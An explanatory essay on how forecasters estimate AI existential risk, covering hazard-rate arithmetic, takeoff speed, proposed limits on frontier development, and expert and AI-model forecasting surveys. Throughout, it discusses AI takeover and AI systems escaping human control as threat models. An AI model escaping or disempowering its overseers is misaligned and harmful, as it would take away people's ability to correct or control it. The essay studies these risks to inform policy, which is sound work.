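The "Radically Agnostic" and "Machines of Loving Grace" outlooks give almost the same total risk. If transformative AI were certain to arrive within the period, the risk would double to 38% under the first outlook and stay at 20% under the second.

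The chain omits some of the routes to extinction in the previous section. Growiec and Prettner assume that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over, and they acknowledge that this assumption leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people. For example, the chain would not include a world war fought with automated drones.

### Where speed enters the chain

Faster AI progress most obviously raises p1, because it makes transformative AI more likely to arrive within the period. Raising p1 from 0.5 to 0.9 in the "Radically Agnostic" row increases the total from 19% to 34%.

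The other three probabilities also depend on speed, for reasons that Growiec and Prettner give. They expect companies and governments to hand decisions to AI because slow human decisions would hold back growth. The lost growth is greater when AI improves faster, so p2 goes up. They list short timelines and racing among the reasons alignment is hard, which affects p3. They also mention harmful side effects of rapid growth, which could turn initially good goals into bad ones and so raise p4.

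Suppose the "Radically Agnostic" forecaster responds to evidence of faster growth by raising p1 to 0.9 and both p2 and p3 to 0.7. Her total rises by 35 points, to 54%. Only 15 of those points come from the earlier arrival. The other 20 come from numbers that a reader would probably take as her views on how dangerous AI is at any speed. She could separate the two by filling in the chain once for fast growth and once for slow growth.

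The value of p4 also depends on the period T. A century may be long enough for both terms of the formula to contribute to the risk, but an AI that starts with good goals and fails slowly may not have killed anyone within ten years. A forecaster who uses a long-run estimate of p4 in a ten-year forecast will therefore overstate the risk.

### From a monthly hazard to a probability

The chain treats each step as a single event and leaves out how long the danger lasts. Growiec and Prettner instead model the time after an AI takeover with a *hazard rate*, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet.

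Let λ be the hazard per month. Over a very short interval of Δt months, the chance of catastrophe is about λ × Δt, so the chance of getting through is 1 − λ × Δt. The chance of getting through the whole period is the product of these factors, one for each interval. For a small number x, the natural logarithm of 1 − x is very close to −x. The logarithm of the product is therefore close to minus the sum of all the λ × Δt terms. As the intervals shrink, that sum becomes the *cumulative hazard* H, which is the area under the hazard curve. The chance of survival is then e^(−H), and

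probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.05 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of H = 0.6 and a 45% probability of catastrophe. Adding up twelve monthly risks of 5% would give 60%, which is too high because a catastrophe can only happen once.

A 75% probability of extinction leaves a 25% chance of survival, so e^(−H) = 0.25 and H = ln 4 = 1.386. H can be greater than 1 because it isn't a probability. Halving it to 0.693 lowers the risk from 75% to 50%. At a starting risk of 10%, H is only 0.105, and halving it lowers the risk to 5.1%. The same proportional improvement in safety therefore reduces the risk by 25 percentage points for someone whose starting estimate is 75%, but by only about 5 for someone whose estimate is 10%.

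### Slowing down an 18-month takeoff

In an illustrative case, a takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Half of the cumulative hazard, H, is *state hazard*, which accrues for each month that a system of a given ability exists, because every month gives it new chances to escape control. The other half is *step hazard*, which accrues for each unit of capability gained, because a stronger system may behave unexpectedly. Each half equals 0.693.

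If the same capability gains take 36 months and nobody learns more about safety, the state part doubles to 1.386 and the step part stays at 0.693. H is then 2.079, and the risk is 87.5%. If the gains take nine months, the state part halves to 0.347, H is 1.040, and the risk is about 65%. The table shows how much these results depend on the split between the two parts.

| Share of H from state hazard at 18 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
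|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 65% | 75% | 87.5% |
| All | 50% | 75% | 94% |

Slowing down never lowers the risk in this table, because the extra time produces no extra safety. In practice, people slow down to use the time to learn more about safety. With the even split, doubling the length multiplies H by 1.5, so the added safety knowledge has to cut the average hazard by more than a third for the slower path to be safer. The required cut would be more than half if all the hazard were state hazard, while any cut would be enough if it were all step hazard.

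The one-third threshold doesn't depend on the starting risk. If the full-speed risk is 10%, doubling the length of the takeoff without gaining new knowledge would raise it to 14.6%, and the same one-third cut would bring it back to 10%. Two people can therefore disagree widely about p(doom) but agree about whether a slower takeoff is safer.

### Risk per unit of time and per unit of progress

The same split underlies an economic argument that faster technological growth may be safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to studies that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, people remain exposed to it for as long as technology stagnates. Growth can lower the risk by bringing protective technologies sooner, and by making people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth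 rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

The dangers along a growth path are of two kinds, state risk and transition risk. Faster growth reduces state risk because acceleration "decreases the time spent at each technology level", according to the 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth*. A transition risk comes from the invention of a new technology and disappears once the technology is established (Goff 2025). Moving dangerous experiments to earlier dates leaves their cumulative risk unchanged, according to a passage from *Existential Risk and Growth* quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, for example because rushed developers make more mistakes.

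The 18-month case shows how much this last condition matters. Suppose the monthly step hazard rises with the square of the pace. Halving the takeoff to nine months now doubles the total step hazard to 1.386 and halves the state hazard to 0.347, so the risk rises to 82%. Doubling the takeoff to 36 months halves the total step hazard and doubles the state hazard, so the risk is again 82%. The safest length is now 18 months. This fits the quoted passage, in which the safest growth rate can be finite but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

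These results don't transfer easily to a ten-year estimate for AI. The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* considers a "sector-neutral acceleration", in which technology as a whole speeds up. If AI capability speeds up while safety research and government don't, people lose much of the benefit that would offset the added risk. Aschenbrenner and Trammell also ask whether a catastrophe *ever* happens, and accept that acceleration may raise the hazard in the short run. A ten-year estimate can rise because a dangerous system arrives sooner, even if the risk that it ever kills everyone stays the same.

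Passing quickly through a dangerous period also helps only if the next period is safer. McAleese treats the creation of superintelligence as a single spike in risk, after which either the catastrophe has happened or the superintelligence can prevent other catastrophes. If a superintelligence remained dangerous for decades, creating it sooner would mean more years of exposure to that danger.

### Where a 75% estimate comes from

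The 75% in the illustrative case is a real judgment, though a loosely held one. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the group published in August 2026. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. The AI Futures Project responded with four options for the United States to use at home:

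1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company publishes.
3. A rule that companies may use AI for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
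4. A limit on the existential risk that each company may create, such as 1% a month, with outside assessors who have the access of an employee.

It considers the fourth option the best if done well, but also the hardest to carry out and the easiest for a government to abuse.

To show how the limit would work, the AI Futures Project gives some numbers "for the sake of example", though it says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. In its example, a full-speed takeoff takes 1.5 years to get from AI that automates all coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Limits on risk reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. There are three frontier companies, so each creates a risk of roughly 1% a month.

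The monthly figure comes from the hazard formula. A 40% probability means H = 0.511. Dividing this equally among three companies over 18 months gives 0.95% per company per month. If the limits stretched the takeoff to 30 months, each company could add only about 0.6% a month to keep the same total.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China is about four to eight months behind the United States. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. It therefore expects the United States to gain at most about a year by acting alone.

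The AI Futures Project's 75% is the probability, given a full-speed takeoff, of a takeover that people can't reverse, which it describes as permanent disempowerment and "possible extinction". Calculating extinction risk also requires the chance of such a takeoff and the chance that a takeover would kill everyone, which the AI Futures Project doesn't give. A forecaster who put the first at 60% this decade and the second at one in three would get an extinction risk of 0.6 × 75% × ⅓ = 15%.

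### Adding safety research to the calculation

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a November 2026 working paper by the economist Li Gan, uses these judgments to build a hazard model in which an AI company can learn to make its systems safer. Gan used Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, then checked the results himself. He states that the numbers follow from the judgments of the AI Futures Project and are not his own estimates. In the model, catastrophe means irreversible loss of human control over AI, and there is no separate figure for extinction.

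The company has a supply of computing power that doubles every six months. At full speed it gives 50% to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. Capability F runs from 0, when AI automates coding, to 1, when it dominates top experts. It rises at the rate

pace = φ(F) × √(computing power used for capability research)

Here φ(F) measures how productive research is with a model of capability F. Gan assumes that this productivity increases tenfold over the takeoff, a version of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Computing power also grows eightfold in 18 months, so research ends up 10 × √8, or about 28, times as fast as it began. The company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

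Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which reduces the danger of every later model. The monthly hazard is

λ = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

At full speed, the two parts are always equal, as in the illustrative case. The hazard, however, rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, and three quarters of H accumulates in the last three months. A month at the final rate would carry a risk of about 70%.

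No one has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so Gan works backwards. He treats the risk limits of the AI Futures Project as a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Each month of research at the usual 5% share must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. After twelve months, 35.6% of the later hazard remains, so H falls from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, which brings the total to 0.511, or a 40% risk. Gan calls this level of productivity the *fitted productivity*, and it rests entirely on one group's guess about what a policy would achieve.

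More computing power speeds up safety research, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. Moving all computing power to safety multiplies that share by 20 but the speed of learning by only 2.7.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Gan then asks whether a government could promise both a *risk ceiling* and a *deadline*. The risk ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The deadline requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival might otherwise overtake.

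Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to safety, for a total of at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, counting the original 18 and the year of delay. If the productivity of safety research were less than 0.57 times the fitted value, even 30 months would be too few, and no rule could satisfy both promises.

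Under Gan's main policy, the company stops advancing for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the full-speed path one year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the company can match the original research effort with 12.5% of its supply instead of 50%. It spends the other 87.5% on safety.

Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. The risk of losing control during the takeoff is 8% at 0.69 times the fitted value and 2% at the fitted value itself. Comparing the 8% with the 75% risk at full speed slightly understates the policy's benefit, because the 75% assumes the fitted value and full speed is more dangerous when safety research is less productive. At half the fitted value, the risk at full speed is 93.5%.

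Customers would get no AI services for 30 months. Gan estimates that they would lose all the value of those services over the first two years but only 13% over five years, because computing power keeps growing and most of the five-year value comes near the end. A government that was sure of the fitted productivity could choose a version that loses less value, with 7.5 months of learning and some service to customers throughout the later development. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value, and the remaining risk would be 8%.

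The monthly ceiling alone would do little to limit the total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 for 30 months gives H = 1.476, or a 77% risk, which is higher than the risk at full speed. The policy's risk is much lower because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end, if at all. A government that cares about the total risk would do better to limit H directly.

The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 didn't change when Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% and lowered the ceiling to match. With a 36-month takeoff they fell to 0.50 and 0.59, but the five-year cost to customers rose from 13% to 43%. He also assumes that companies obey, that outsiders can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends once AI dominates top experts. The last assumption is the most doubtful, since AI at that level could still take over the following year.

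### When the same delay gives different results

Several of the rules that Gan studies delay AI by the same 12 months. At the fitted productivity, they leave very different risks.

| Rule, with a 12-month delay | Risk of losing control |
|---|---|
| No rule (full speed, no delay) | 75% |
| Use only older models for AI research | 68% |
| Slow down whenever the hazard reaches the ceiling | 64.5% |
| Pause, with all computing power for customers | 63% |
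| Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 20% |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% |
| Learn for a year, then follow the full-speed path | 2% |

How much a rule slows AI down is therefore a poor guide to how much safer it is. The rules near the top of the table either add little safety research or add their delay late, when each extra month is spent with a very dangerous model. A month's pause at the start, with the usual share for safety, lowers H by the learning gained times the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard of waiting, which is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 = 0.117. This reduction shrinks as the takeoff continues, and from month 15.9 a pause adds to the risk.

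If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points because they only lengthen the exposure. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the company would come back with more computing power and pass through the most dangerous levels faster. This assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If rushing made each step more dangerous, the fast catch-up could raise the risk instead, which is the worry about a stock of unused chips.

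The table seems to contradict the AI Futures Project, which prefers a ceiling on risk to fixed minimum shares of computing power. It argues that minimum shares mostly slow the early part of takeoff, while time is more valuable later, when smarter AI can help with alignment. It also expects a ceiling to push companies towards safer designs, an effect that Gan's model leaves out. His main scenario also assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout. When he lets its productivity triple over the takeoff, the ceiling leaves a risk of 10% and the minimum shares leave 12%, so the ceiling becomes the safer policy. When productivity is a quarter of the fitted value throughout, the ceiling leaves a risk of more than 99%, because the company spends so long just under it.

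Lessons from early models may not apply to later ones, which weakens the case for learning first. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about the first dangerous system relies on a similar claim. If half of the knowledge is lost over the takeoff, learning for a year and then following the full-speed path no longer stays under the ceiling at the fitted productivity. Gan also compared start dates for a 12-month pause that moves research computing power to safety. In his main scenario, starting at once is best and leaves a risk of 15%. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is also lost, the best time to start is month 9.2, which leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for starting at once.

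## What forecasters say when the speed of progress is fixed

A survey can separate beliefs about speed from beliefs about danger by asking people to assume a given rate of AI progress and estimate only the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in May and June 2026 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it has surveyed in regular "waves" since June 2025. In September it asked AI models a similar question.

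LEAP began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers every wave, and the Forecasting Research Institute counts 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first and the eighth. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

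### The slow and rapid scenarios

LEAP's three scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anybody uses it. An ability counts only if an AI is reliable at it and costs no more than a 2025 professional working for the same time.

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It reviews research literature as well as a good PhD student but rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than people.
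- In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. It writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own.

The moderate scenario falls between them. Even the slow scenario involves substantial progress, and one critic put the chance of reaching it by 2030 below 0.1%. For comparison, Metaculus forecasters expected a reliable general household robot only in mid-2032. But one of the survey's designers said some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. Two panellists could therefore give the same answer while picturing very different amounts of progress from today.

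### What the experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the probability that AI directly causes a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's estimate.

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
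|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid risk ÷ slow risk | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The Institute describes the difference between slow and rapid progress as roughly fivefold. That fits the two later dates, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. A likely reason is that AI in the slow scenario would hardly be able to kill hundreds of millions of people by 2030, but would have decades after that to develop the ability.

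The twelvefold figure is also fragile because it depends on a very small number. If the median expert had answered 0.2% instead of 0.08%, the ratio for 2030 would have been five too. People are bad at distinguishing such small probabilities. In a 2023 survey, the Institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two formats. The median was 5% when people gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike.

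The speed of AI progress makes much less difference to the panel's forecasts of ordinary harm. The median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion, or 52% more, if it is rapid. Criminals already cause nearly $21 billion in losses a year with today's tools, whereas no existing AI seems able to kill a tenth of humanity.

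The forecasts can be turned into yearly hazards. If progress is rapid, they imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2030, about 0.2% a year from then until 2050, and about 0.1% a year for the rest of the century. That is an odd pattern, since AI in this scenario reaches the level of the best humans only around the end of 2030. One might expect the yearly risk to jump at that point. The AI Futures Project's example puts a 75% risk of takeover into the 18 months that lead up to a similar level. The median expert apparently expects no such dangerous period, even if AI progresses rapidly. (The medians for different dates may come from different people, so perhaps no single expert believes exactly this.)

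### Reasons for the forecasts

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

The panel does expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035. For the median expert, that implies about a 31% chance by 2035, roughly a hundred times the 0.3% for a global catastrophe by 2030. These forecasts support the optimists' argument that there will be warnings,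 but the argument also depends on governments acting on them in time, which is harder if progress is rapid.

The Institute's summary gives no superforecaster medians for the global catastrophe in each scenario, so the fivefold difference applies only to experts' forecasts. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about the smaller event, but they may not be more pessimistic about the global catastrophe.

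The panel also forecast global catastrophes from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone, which leaves about five percentage points for other causes. With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. An AI risk of 2% would imply a total of about 6.7%, which again leaves about five points for other causes. Medians don't subtract exactly, but these figures give no sign that the panel expects rapid AI progress to protect people from nuclear war or natural pandemics, a benefit on which the safety argument for haste relies.

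These forecasts are for a catastrophe that most people could survive. The median expert puts the chance of one by 2050 at 5% if progress is rapid. If, for illustration, one in ten such catastrophes killed everyone, her estimate of extinction risk would be 0.5%. Even the full 5% is half of Hubinger's lower bound of 10% for extinction by 2036. Convincing the median expert that progress will be rapid would therefore not bring her close to his estimate, unless he expects AI to go far beyond what she considers rapid.

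### Why the 23% chance of rapid progress was not a probability

Calculating a single total from these figures also requires the probability of each scenario. LEAP's first wave asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which left 49% for moderate progress. The Institute reported these answers as the chances of each scenario by 2030, which the survey had not asked for.

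A pseudonymous blogger explains the difference, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. To adapt one of titotal's examples, suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, because people disagree about what counts. The average share she should expect is

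0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Her best answer differs from her 23% whether answers are scored by squared or absolute error. The Institute uses squared error, so her best answer is 36%. Under absolute error, it would be 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case.

Few respondents are likely to have worked this out in the middle of a long survey. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted he had misread it. The Institute's own report described the question in two ways, both wrong. Some respondents probably gave their probability of rapid progress and others the expected share of the panel, and nobody can now tell who answered which question.

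The Institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that events most closely match the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that people may not agree in 2030 on which scenario came true, but that it will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. It also trusts the panel as a whole more than any one member. titotal accepts that scoring is useful and that the error affects only one of 18 questions, but would ask people directly for their own probabilities and add a separate question that the Institute can score.

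The labels are also broader than they sound. Respondents had to choose the best match out of three options, so "slow" includes a complete stall and "rapid" includes superintelligence. These problems make the 23% and 28% unreliable weights for combining the risk forecasts from wave 9, but they don't undermine the forecasts themselves, because respondents gave those probabilities directly.

### AI models as forecasters

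On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a website on which AI models forecast catastrophes. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each model family. The first four were Opus 5, Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The Institute repeats this every week and publishes the median of the four forecasts.

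The first forecasts, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2030 figure is close to the LEAP experts' 0.3%, but the later ones are two to three times the experts' 2% and 5%. The forecasts also vary by model. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra 7.5%.

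AIRO tests the effect of speed by asking each model to predict the best ECI score six months ahead. The median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176, nine points above Astra's September score of 167. A gain of nine points in half a year would be faster than Epoch's trend of 14 points a year. Each model then assumed that the score would instead reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a level with a one-in-four chance of being exceeded according to that forecast. This assumption raised its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the Institute gives the combined increase as a factor of 1.42. That would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

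These results don't show that the AI models' forecasts depend much less on speed than the LEAP experts' do, because the experts' factor of twelve for 2030 compares two extremes. AIRO compares a mildly fast outcome with a forecast that makes no assumption about speed. The equivalent comparison in LEAP, between rapid progress and no assumption, gives a factor of 3.3. If assuming a 25th-percentile score lowered the models' forecasts by the same factor of 1.42, they would be about twice as high in the fast case as in the slow one. Even then, LEAP's assumption would be far larger, because AIRO's covers one score next March, while LEAP's rapid scenario has AI matching the best humans by the end of 2030.

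It is also unclear how much the models add to what people have already written. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question in a survey, the corresponding range was 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

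Unlike Kauk's models, AIRO's have web access, so they can look up LEAP's results before answering. All four come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and may share blind spots. The Institute's best argument for trusting them is that an AI model matched superforecasters on the Institute's forecasting benchmark in July. But that benchmark can only score questions with known answers, and none of those questions concerned the death of a tenth of humanity.

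Changes in AIRO over time will also be hard to interpret. Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the cheapest prices to 13.2% at the most expensive, but newer models didn't give higher estimates. As AIRO replaces its models with stronger ones, its forecasts could change even if the world has become no more dangerous. The Institute could check for this by running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks.

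### Fixing the date of AGI

LEAP's scenarios specify how far AI advances by 2030. Before 2025, a forecaster on an online forum instead estimated the risk of existential catastrophe given different arrival dates for AGI.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arriving then | Risk if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

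This forecaster put the overall risk at about 50%, and would have raised it only to 60% if certain that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030. Timing matters little because of how the forecaster divided the futures that go well. In 10% of all futures, alignment is fairly easy and extra time adds almost nothing. In another 20%, researchers solve it mostly through hard technical work. A later date probably helps there, though it may not give them more time with the powerful systems they most need to study. In the last 20%, governments and companies also slow AI down. The forecaster was unsure whether a later date helps in these futures, because companies that are more reckless might be leading by then, but guessed that it helps slightly by allowing more warnings.

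The forum forecaster's risk is only 1.4 times as high for the earliest date as for the latest, while the LEAP expert's is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Part of the reason is that a 45% risk can't become five times as large. Cumulative hazard has no upper limit, so it allows a fairer comparison. Its ratio is about 1.8 for the forum forecaster and still about five for the LEAP expert. In percentage points, however, the forum forecaster's risk varies more, by 20 points, while the LEAP expert's risk by 2050 varies by only four.

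The two forecasts also differ in whether AGI is certain to arrive. The forum forecaster assumes it does and asks how much the date matters, while in LEAP's slow scenario AGI might not arrive this century. If AGI carried a 10% risk however quickly it came, and was certain to arrive by 2100 after rapid progress but only 20% likely to after slow progress, the risks by 2100 would be 10% and 2%. Those are the median expert's answers, yet in this example speed makes AGI no more dangerous. The 20% is probably too low, since the panel gives AGI an 80% chance overall of arriving before 2100. So some of LEAP's fivefold difference probably reflects greater danger when AGI comes quickly, but we can't tell from the survey how much.

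### Fixing an ability

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* examines particular AI abilities instead of the speed of progress. In the study, 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The generalists gave similar estimates.

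These two numbers also limit the probability the experts could have given to AI reaching that level in time. The 0.3% is an average over futures with and without the ability. If the risk is 1.5% with the ability and can't be negative without it, the probability of the ability can be at most 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 20%. That fits the experts' other answers, since most expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025.

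A forecaster who stood by her answers should then have raised her estimate to 1.5%. She might reasonably not have done so if seeing AI pass the test so early made her doubt that the test measures much of what it takes to start an epidemic. People often learn things from how a condition comes true that they did not anticipate when they answered the question.

Experts in the study also estimated the effect of safeguards. The median estimate of risk rose to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies protected their models against misuse and laws required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. According to these experts, the response to a new ability could matter almost as much as the ability itself. LEAP's scenarios don't specify how governments and companies would respond to rapid progress, so each panellist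 has to guess.

### Why a conditional forecast may not measure the effect of speed

LEAP's experts consider a future with rapid AI progress five times as dangerous by 2050 as one with slow progress. Rapid progress tends to come with other things that affect risk, so speeding AI up would not necessarily multiply the risk by five.

An invented example can reproduce the experts' 2050 figures with no effect of speed at all. Suppose there is an even chance that the coming years bring a reckless race between AI companies or a careful, cooperative approach. Racing carries a 5.5% risk of catastrophe at any speed, and the careful approach 0.5%. Racing leads to rapid progress 90% of the time and the careful approach 10% of the time. Rapid progress and slow progress are then equally likely overall, and

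risk if rapid = 0.9 × 5.5% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 5%

risk if slow = 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%

In this case, all the danger comes from the race, so slowing AI down without ending the race would not change the risk. Someone who learned only that progress had been rapid would still be right to raise her estimate of the risk, since rapid progress suggests a race.

The panel's own answers suggest a real factor of this kind. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In futures with such restrictions, progress is probably slower and governments also take the danger seriously. The ratio between the two scenarios would then overstate the effect of speed.

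Other factors could hide part of the effect. Companies may progress fastest in futures where alignment turns out to be easy, because they don't have to stop and fix dangerous models. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, so progress would be slow in a more violent world. And a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity in 2029 would probably hold AI back, so it would count towards the 2030 risk under slow progress even if rapid AI development had caused it.

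A survey about the economy shows that forecasters, when asked, can distinguish what they expect to happen if AI progress is rapid from what they expect AI to cause. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is also based on scenarios of AI progress, and its survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). If progress is rapid, experts expect the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, but they attribute only about half of that decline to AI.

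LEAP asked no similar question about catastrophes, and the Institute claims only that its scenarios "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress. The panellists' reasons support that claim. They said that speed itself leaves less time to adapt, so they believe rapid progress causes at least part of the difference. Their estimates of the risk from other causes did not change, which is weak evidence against one alternative explanation, that they imagined rapid progress in a world that was more dangerous in every way.

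A better survey question would describe an event that changes the speed of AI and little else. For example, a survey could ask how the risk would change if a fire at a chip factory delayed every AI company by a year, or if a chance discovery halved the cost of training. AIRO gets its forecasts from models, so it could ask hundreds of such questions without fatigue affecting the answers. Its launch paper already includes early forecasts of the risk under different policies, but these have the same weakness as LEAP's scenarios. A government that adopts a strict AI policy has probably seen something that alarmed it, so the risk could look higher under the policy even if the policy made everyone safer.

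## Combining scenarios, and finding why estimates disagree

LEAP's conditional forecasts let us calculate how much a person's total estimate of the risk would shift if they changed their mind about how fast AI will progress. If the median expert became certain that progress will be rapid, their estimate of the risk by 2100 would about double. That is far too little to explain why some people put the risk at 20% and others at a fraction of 1%.

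### How far speed can move the total

The median expert's risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 was 2% for slow progress, 10% for rapid and 5% with no assumption. With the panel's average weights of 28% for slow, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid, the risk under moderate progress, m, has to satisfy

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × m + 0.23 × 10% = 5%

which makes m about 4.4%. The table keeps the risk within each scenario fixed and changes only the weights. The columns for 2030 and 2050 use the same method.

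| Weights (slow, moderate, rapid) | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28%, 49%, 23% | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

No choice of weights can raise the 2100 total above 10%, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. To reach 20%, an expert with these views would have to raise her estimate of the risk under rapid progress.

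The weights are the weakest part of this exercise, because respondents probably interpreted the question behind them differently and the panel answered it about a year before it forecast the risks. The risk forecasts can be used to check the weights. Suppose someone puts the risk by 2050 at 1% under slow progress, 2% overall and 5% under rapid progress. If moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, they can consistently give rapid progress a chance of at most (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 25%. The same calculation gives limits of 24% for 2030 and 37.5% for 2100. The panel's 23% weight on rapid progress is just below the lowest of these limits.

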